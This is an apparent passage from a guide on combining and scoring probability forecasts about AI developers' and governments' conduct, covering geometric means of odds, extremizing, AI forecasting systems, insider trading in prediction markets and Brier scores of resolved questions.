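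The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after combining their forecasts. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, each forecaster can double their own odds before combining, or the group can double the combined odds. With ordinary averages of probabilities, updating first gives 47.5% in this example, while combining first gives 48.5%.

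A single careless forecast can badly distort the geometric mean. If the forecaster at 20% had said 0.1% instead, it would have fallen from 31% to 7%, and a forecast of zero would have reduced it to zero. The median would have stayed at 30% in both cases, so it is safer when some members of a group are careless.

The example's later correction for OpenAI's own findings, which lowered 46% to 41%, would reduce the combined forecast from 31% to 30%. This change is much smaller than the disagreement between the three methods, so the running example uses 31% from here on.

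### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages away from 50%, a technique called extremizing. Forecasters usually do this by raising the combined odds to a power greater than 1.

Making an average forecast more extreme can help when people hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each will say 75%, and so will their average. But someone who had both pieces would multiply the ratios to get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Squaring the odds of the average forecast gives the same answer ($3^2=9$). *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this reason and a second one, which is that random errors near 0% or 100% can only go far in one direction, so they pull averages towards the middle.

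If both people had instead found the *same* piece of evidence, 75% would already be right and 90% would be overconfident. Collins argues in *Better forecasting* that extremizing imitates what people would conclude if they shared their information, so it isn't needed when they all have the same information already.

Applying an exponent of 1.5 to the running example gives

$$0.45^{1.5}\approx0.30,\qquad\frac{0.30}{1.30}\approx23\%$$

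This would be a mistake because the forecasters have very little private evidence to pool. All three estimates rely on the pauses of 2026, and the 46% is an updated version of the 30%.

The exponent is also wrong because it pushes the forecast away from 50%, when it should push it away from wherever the forecasters started. This matters for any rare event. Suppose two people both start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 that a halt is coming. Each will say 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 50%, but squaring the odds of the 25% forecast gives 10%, the base rate they started from. In the running example, pushing the average away from the 30% base rate with the same exponent of 1.5 would give 32%, not 23%.

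Forecasters who want to extremize should base the exponent on the same group's results on past questions answered under similar conditions. A group that has never scored its forecasts together has no basis for extremizing, so its exponent should stay at 1.

### AI forecasting systems

A forecaster can now add forecasts from AI systems to the group's at little cost. These systems are usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that makes it search for evidence and work through the question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one, from the company FutureSearch, that took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and cited 212 sources.

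Their results are close to those of the best humans. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot over so few questions. The Preseen system was 40th in the summer contest when the blog reported on it, before the contest had finished. Only two of the top ten humans from the spring were in the top ten again, along with two of the AIs. Metaculus' forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer contest and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030.

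Forecasters have less reason to trust these systems on the conditional questions that predictions of rivals' conduct depend on, such as "If OpenAI halts, will Anthropic?" Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected AI to improve gradually at these questions, and still thought it worse than top superforecasters. They also said that telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't work well, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. A forecaster who uses one for the example question should therefore check that its answers for "after an incident" and "without an incident", weighted by the probability of each case, average out to its overall answer.

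Several systems may also make the same mistake. When the blog asked FutureSearch and Preseen about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because many such systems use the same few underlying models, which have learned from much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those were exam-style questions, so the figure for forecasts could be quite different.

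If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters would. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only 1.2, so the last nine add almost nothing.

It therefore makes sense to combine similar systems' forecasts with each other before combining them with other forecasts. Suppose five AI systems all give the example question 10%. Counting them as five extra people alongside the three estimates above would lower the forecast from 31% to 16%, while counting them as one person would lower it to 24%. Even counting them as one may give them too much weight, since AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated the AI progress that could push a developer to stop.

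### Traders with inside knowledge

A market price also combines people's forecasts, and those with more money or more confidence have more influence on it. For questions about developers, the best-informed traders would be the developers' own employees. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week.

Insiders are useful to forecasters because they move the price towards the truth. But other traders lose money to them and may stay away, which leaves fewer people to correct the price when no insider is trading. Insiders can also influence the outcome they are betting on. For example, an employee who had bet on a late release could delay it by finding a reason to repeat a safety test.

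Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Asterisk (2026), the head of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts as an alternative to markets, examined 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Markets with more trading tended to be more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. He thought the markets on AI, which had about $25 million in trades altogether, were not good enough to help anyone make a decision. Many covered trivial questions, such as which model would top a popularity ranking that week.

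Inside knowledge matters most to a forecaster when a price jumps without any public news. Suppose the market price on the example question doubles overnight. If a developer has secretly decided to halt, there might be a 40% chance of such a jump, because somebody who knows would trade. If the chance is only 5% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a forecast of 31% should rise to 78%. But in a small market, one rich enthusiast or a false rumour can double the price. If that raises the 5% to 20%, the ratio falls to 2 and the forecast should rise only to 47%.

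If companies' rules against insider trading work, a quiet market is only weak evidence that no halt is coming. Staff can trade on what they know in a company's internal market, such as Google's, but outsiders usually can't see the prices.

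## Keeping score: how past forecasts have done

A forecaster who gives the example question 31% will get a score once 2027 is over, but one score can't show whether the methods behind the forecast work. Earlier forecasts about developers and governments might show this, but few have resolved, and most of the ones that have were about events that hardly anyone expected.

Forecasts of AI capability have a longer record than forecasts of what developers and governments will do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents were roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project predicted that the best model would score 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. The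 project also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A forecaster could avoid both errors and still misjudge whether a board will stop a training run, so the two records should be kept separate.

Some questions fall between the two. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, which resolved Yes, was about whether OpenAI would report a model with at least a "Medium" autonomy risk before safeguards. A Yes resolution required both a capable model and a company willing to publish the rating. This question is not in the table of settled questions below.

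### Settled questions

Two of the six questions in the table, the Metaculus questions on pausing and on a joint statement, appeared in earlier sections. AABoyles (2020) asked, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, whether a company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (Metaculus, 2024) was about what would happen to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025* (Metaculus, 2025) was about release timing.

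The remaining question, Metaculus' *LLM training paused for dangerous capability*, was conditional. Forecasters gave one probability of a pause if a language model passed a test of "ARA" (autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep itself running) before 2025, and another if none did, which turned out to be the case.

| Event | Forecast | When | Outcome | Brier score |
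|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI company commits to a windfall clause by 2025 | 1% | Final | No | 0.0001 |
| Training pause over a dangerous capability, given that no model passes the ARA test | 1% | Final | No | 0.0001 |
| The US revokes or materially amends Biden's order before November 2028 | 89% | Final, January 2025 | Yes | 0.012 |
| OpenAI announces GPT-5 in 2025 | 99.9% | Final, August 2025 | Yes | 0.000001 |
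| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% | Mid-2025 | No | 0.0006 |
| Three developers jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026 | 10% | Mid-2025 | No | 0.01 |

The average score is 0.004, far better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time, but much of that difference comes from forecasts being made late. By January 2025, Donald Trump had won an election after promising to repeal Biden's order, and he revoked it on his first day in office. The 99.9% for GPT-5 is the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when the outcome was almost certain.

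The pause question shows how much a forecast's score depends on its date. The forecast was 5% in October 2024, 2.5% in mid-2025, 0.3% that September and 0.1% in November. The same crowd's Brier score is therefore 0.0025 or 0.000001, depending on whether the first or last of these is scored. For the joint statement, Metaculus was at 0.5% by November 2025, which cuts the score from 0.01 to 0.000025. Most of this improvement came from the passage of time, since a developer is less likely to act within two months than within a year.

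Metaculus partly deals with this by setting a "spot scoring time" soon after a question opens. For the pause question, that time was 4 March 2024, three days after opening. A forecast from that date would be a much better test than any in the table.

Comparing an old forecast with a recent one is also unfair to people who don't update. In May 2025, one forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 34% chance of new US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights that year. The crowd's forecast was 55% at the time but fell to 10% by December, so the same 34% went from 21 points below the crowd to 24 points above it.

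A good score for a market's final price can also reflect traders' inside information rather than their forecasting skill. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* quotes a trader on a 2023 market about a public statement on AI risk. She had already signed the statement and had heard a rumour of when it would come out, so she stayed up until two in the morning refreshing the page and bet as soon as it appeared.

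### Outcomes that are harder to score

jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee before January*, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and only OpenAI got a Yes. Their *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses on January* had the same result. (Under such a clause, a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building human-level AI and to help it instead.) With their question about pauses over dangerous capabilities, that makes nine outcomes and two Yeses.

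The 22% figure is a poor base rate for safety measures because OpenAI's charter had contained its clause since 2018, and only the committee was new. Having a clause is also much easier than acting on it. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would use its clause before 2026 and a 12% chance that it would before 2031.

In the five items of *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in*, Metaculus forecasters predicted whether Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis would sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. None of them did. The crowd scored 82.5 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A constant forecast of 89% that each person wouldn't sign would have scored about the same.

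Some forecasts are never scored. Forecasters gave a 3% chance of a training pause if a model passed the ARA test, three times the chance they gave if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast, and nobody can tell how good it was. This will happen often with forecasts of how one developer responds to another, because one forecast in every conditional pair is annulled. Metaculus also annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), where forecasters had given a 90% chance that the government would decide a model had passed a certain training size.

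A forecast's score can also depend on how the question's wording is interpreted. In January 2025 forecasters gave 75% to Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, which had a deadline at the end of that year. That month the Biden administration published a rule that, among other things, restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. The Trump administration later said it would not enforce the rule, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*. The 75% forecast scores 0.06 if a published but unenforced rule counts as enacted, and 0.56 if it doesn't.

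### Questions still open

These questions all have deadlines at the end of 2026, so they don't belong in the record yet:

| Event | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on its AI's autonomy | 10% | July 2026 |
| The US enacts an AI safety statute or executive order | 21% | July 2026 |
| The US applies export control directives to more American models | 52% | June 2026 |
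| A major AI company pauses any research or training for safety reasons | 13% | June 2026 |
| A major tech company pauses or limits AI development over safety | 25% | May 2026 |

The forecast in the top row comes from Metaculus' *Will the CEO of OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet (Google) publicly commit to*. It had been 15% in September 2025 and 22% that October. Metaculus lists highly visible incidents among the factors that might prompt a commitment, and several such incidents became public soon after the July forecast.

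Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew 820 forecasters, the most of any question here. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) was a response to the government's recent suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was about whether "something like this" would happen again that year. Question writers often react to news in this way, so the record of forecasts may leave out the first and most surprising case.

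The crowd's 13% forecast could damage its reputation the most. OpenAI's August pause meets the terms of Kalshi's contract, so the market should resolve Yes, and a forecast of 13% would then score 0.76. Including it with the six settled questions would worsen the average score from 0.004 to 0.11.

It is safer to score all the questions that share a deadline together, after the deadline has passed. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes on any day, but can usually resolve No only at the end. Suppose ten questions each have a 20% chance and close in December. By October, two may have resolved Yes and none No, which makes 20% look far too low, even though two Yeses out of ten would match the forecast. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found a similar problem among questions about when something would happen. Seven of 41 had resolved, six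 of them earlier than forecasters expected, but the slow ones were still open.

### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists for two days. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The workshop's report gives the median forecasts, with a warning that they have "low to moderate resilience". No official grading seems to exist, so the right-hand column below is a judgement based on public events up to November 2026.

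| Forecast | Median | Deadline | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the largest developers jointly commit to constrain capabilities development or deployment | 50% | Before 2027 | Disputable |
| The US requires reporting of large training runs | 15% | By 2026 | Arguably yes |
| The US restricts computing capacity | 15% | By 2027 | Not so far |
| Sam Altman publicly opposes AI racing | About 25% | By 2025 | Probably no, but vague |
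| The US and China sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs | 16% | By 2030 | Open |

The workshop's worst forecast was on reporting. Participants put the chance of a reporting requirement at 15%, and about half a year later, Biden's October 2023 order required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size. If that counts, the forecast scores 0.72. It doesn't count if the requirement had to be in force at the deadline, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The report doesn't give the criteria that would decide this.

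The joint commitment is just as hard to judge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set, which sounds very much like a commitment to constrain development or deployment. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whichever way a judge rules. But the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 10% on a similar question would score 0.81 if Seoul counted there and 0.01 if it didn't. The crowd later forecast 0.5%, which suggests that almost nobody thought it counted.

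If Seoul doesn't count as such a commitment, the workshop's forecast was much too optimistic. At a constant rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2026 implies about a 40% chance by the end of 2025, and in that case no commitment had been made by then.

Participants also thought that the US was three times as likely to restrict computing by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first (30%, compared with 10%). They defined this as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that drew a public statement of concern from a head of state or another senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, so whether one has happened depends partly on what politicians say. No restriction came by 2025, so the score is 0.09 if some incident drew such a statement and 0.01 if none did.

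### Who grades the long scenarios

AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 itself, early in 2026. For numbers, it worked out how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, and got about 65%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Few of the claims for 2025 were about what companies would do, and the authors treated them unevenly:

| Claim | The authors' comment | Difficulty |
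|---|---|---|
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leading company | The lead was more like 0 to 2 months | They didn't name the leader |
| The leading company has a written specification for its model's behaviour | True, but an easy prediction | It was already true at publication |
| The leading company focuses on AI that speeds up AI research | AI helps a lot with coding, less with other research | This grades the AI, not the company's priorities |
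| The company assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests | Only about the model's hacking and bioweapons abilities | The assurance itself gets no grade |
| Companies update models frequently instead of finishing them | Releases have become more frequent | "Frequently" has no definition |

Readers raised some of these objections. One asked how the authors could grade the lead without saying who had it. The same reader had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave that prediction a B or B-minus.

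The 65% figure has no equivalent for conduct. Revenue growth can be measured as a fraction of the predicted speed, but a board's vote on whether to slow down can't. In any case, the most important claims about conduct, such as China stealing a model and the vote on whether to keep racing, are set in 2027.

After 2027, a grader will have to decide which of these the authors meant. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to give the most likely answer on high-level matters such as government involvement, so it would be fair to mark them down if the US government stays out of AI development, but not if a detail such as the leaked memo proves wrong. They also thought the ending in which the race continues was more likely than the one in which the company slows down. The partial pauses of 2026 are mild evidence against this, although a different kind of warning sign prompted them.

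In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted how AI developers and the US government would act. He expected the government to start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which remains an open question. He also expected companies to increase their spending on AI towards a trillion dollars, and their investment has exceeded his projections. His prediction that openly available models would fade looks wrong, since developers, especially in China, have kept releasing strong ones. But he may have meant only that the very best models would stay private, which they have.

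Aschenbrenner has not graded the essay himself, but readers have. In a two-year scorecard, one grader judged the claim about open models wrong, the forecast of a government project undecided and the spending forecast on track. The grader read each ambiguous claim as a careful reader would have in 2024, and wrote down in advance what would change each verdict. Reading ambiguous claims this way is sensible for any old forecast, because the author can nearly always find an interpretation that fits what happened.

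Predictions with several parts can also be scored generously. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*, the report's publishers call their prediction "partially resolved" because the Supreme Court hasn't ruled.

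A partial success can't be given a Brier score. If a forecaster had given the order an 80% chance, and the Supreme Court a 15% chance of striking it down after that, the whole prediction had a 12% chance, and it shouldn't get half credit if only one part comes true. Manifold's *SOAI#10* market, which stood at 82% in April 2026, is about how the report will grade itself, and it would be a serious mistake to read the 82% as the chance that the Supreme Court strikes down the order.

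### What a small record can show

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events, and none happens. If 5% was right, the chance of this is

$$0.95^{20}\approx36\%$$

and if the true rate was 15%, it is

$$0.85^{20}\approx4\%$$

The result is about nine times as likely under the 5% rate, so it is decent evidence that the forecaster's estimate wasn't far too low. But it doesn't rule out that 5% was too high. If the true rate was 2%, there was a 67% chance that none of the events would happen, so 2% fits the result even better than 5% does. About 74 such events in a row would have to not happen for the result to be ten times as likely under 2% as under 5%.

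This assumes that the events are unrelated. At the other extreme, all twenty could depend on one thing, so that either all happen or none do. The chance of none happening is then 95% if the forecasts are right and 85% if the true rate is 15%. The ratio between these chances falls from nine to 1.1, and the twenty questions provide only as much evidence as one.

Questions about developers are usually somewhere in between. Suppose each of the twenty events can happen only after a serious incident, and then has a 50% chance. Each event's overall chance is 5% if the chance of an incident is 10%, and 15% if it is 30%. None of the events happens about 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, so seeing none favors 5% over 15% by a ratio of only 1.3. If there is an incident, about ten of the twenty events will happen together, and a forecaster who had correctly said 5% would seem to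 have been wrong by a factor of ten.

The summer of 2026 may provide a small example of this. Forecasters on Manifold at some point gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027. If judges decide that the 2026 pauses satisfy this question and the two pause questions in the table of open questions, events with forecasts of 16%, 13% and 25% will all have happened. Largely the same incidents led to all three, so the evidence is closer to that from a single event with a forecast of between 13% and 25%. Treating the events as independent would give a joint chance of about 0.5% and make the forecasters look far more wrong about pauses than the evidence supports.

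By the same reasoning, the good scores on pauses before 2026 should count as little more than one observation. Forecasts on the Metaculus question, its Manifold copy (at 12%) and the question about dangerous capabilities all scored well because no developer paused.

### A scoring routine

A forecaster can start with a log. An entry for the example question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
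|---|---|
| Question | The example question, with its nine rules |
| Forecast | 31% on 30 November 2026 |
| Benchmark | 11%, from counting only halts that meet the rules |
| Reasons | Partial pauses in 2026; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved; no binding agreement between rivals |
| Type | Pause |
| Shared cause | A serious incident at a developer in 2027 |

This is the same dated record that guards against hindsight bias, so the forecaster should add each revision on a new line and keep the old ones. The forecaster should also fix the scoring dates in advance, for example the day of the first forecast and six months before the deadline. Otherwise, several updates in December 2027 could make a poor forecast look good.

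The benchmark should require no skill, and the forecaster has to choose it before knowing the outcome. If there is no halt in 2027, the 31% forecast scores 0.10 and the 11% benchmark scores 0.01, where lower is better. If there is a halt, the forecast scores 0.48 and the benchmark 0.79. So the forecaster will lose to the benchmark in most years even if 31% is exactly right. On average, 31% beats 11% only if the true chance is above 21%, the midpoint. It will take many questions to find out whether the extra work was worth it.

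Grouping scores by question type is useful because a forecaster who is good at one type may not be good at another. Someone can know OpenAI's release habits well and have no idea how Congress will vote. The six settled questions above include two on pauses and one each on a pledge, a joint agreement, a government order and a release date, which is too few of each type to show which ones the crowd forecasts well. A forecaster who answers twenty or thirty questions a year will learn which types they are good at sooner than one who waits for the famous questions.

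The temptation after a bad year is to correct too much. Suppose a forecaster has given 20% to thirty events and ten of them happened, instead of the expected six. If the events were unrelated and 20% was right, there was still a 6% chance of ten or more. Treating every future 20% as 33% would put too much trust in thirty cases. A gentler correction adds some imaginary cases in which the forecaster was perfectly calibrated. With fifty of those, the new figure is

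$$\frac{50\times0.20+10}{50+30}=25\%$$

The number fifty is a matter of judgement. It should be larger for someone with a good record on similar questions and smaller for a beginner.

Before making even this correction, the forecaster should check the column for shared causes. If six of the ten events followed from a single incident, those six should count as one. That leaves 25 events, of which five happened, or exactly 20%, so there is no reason to change anything.
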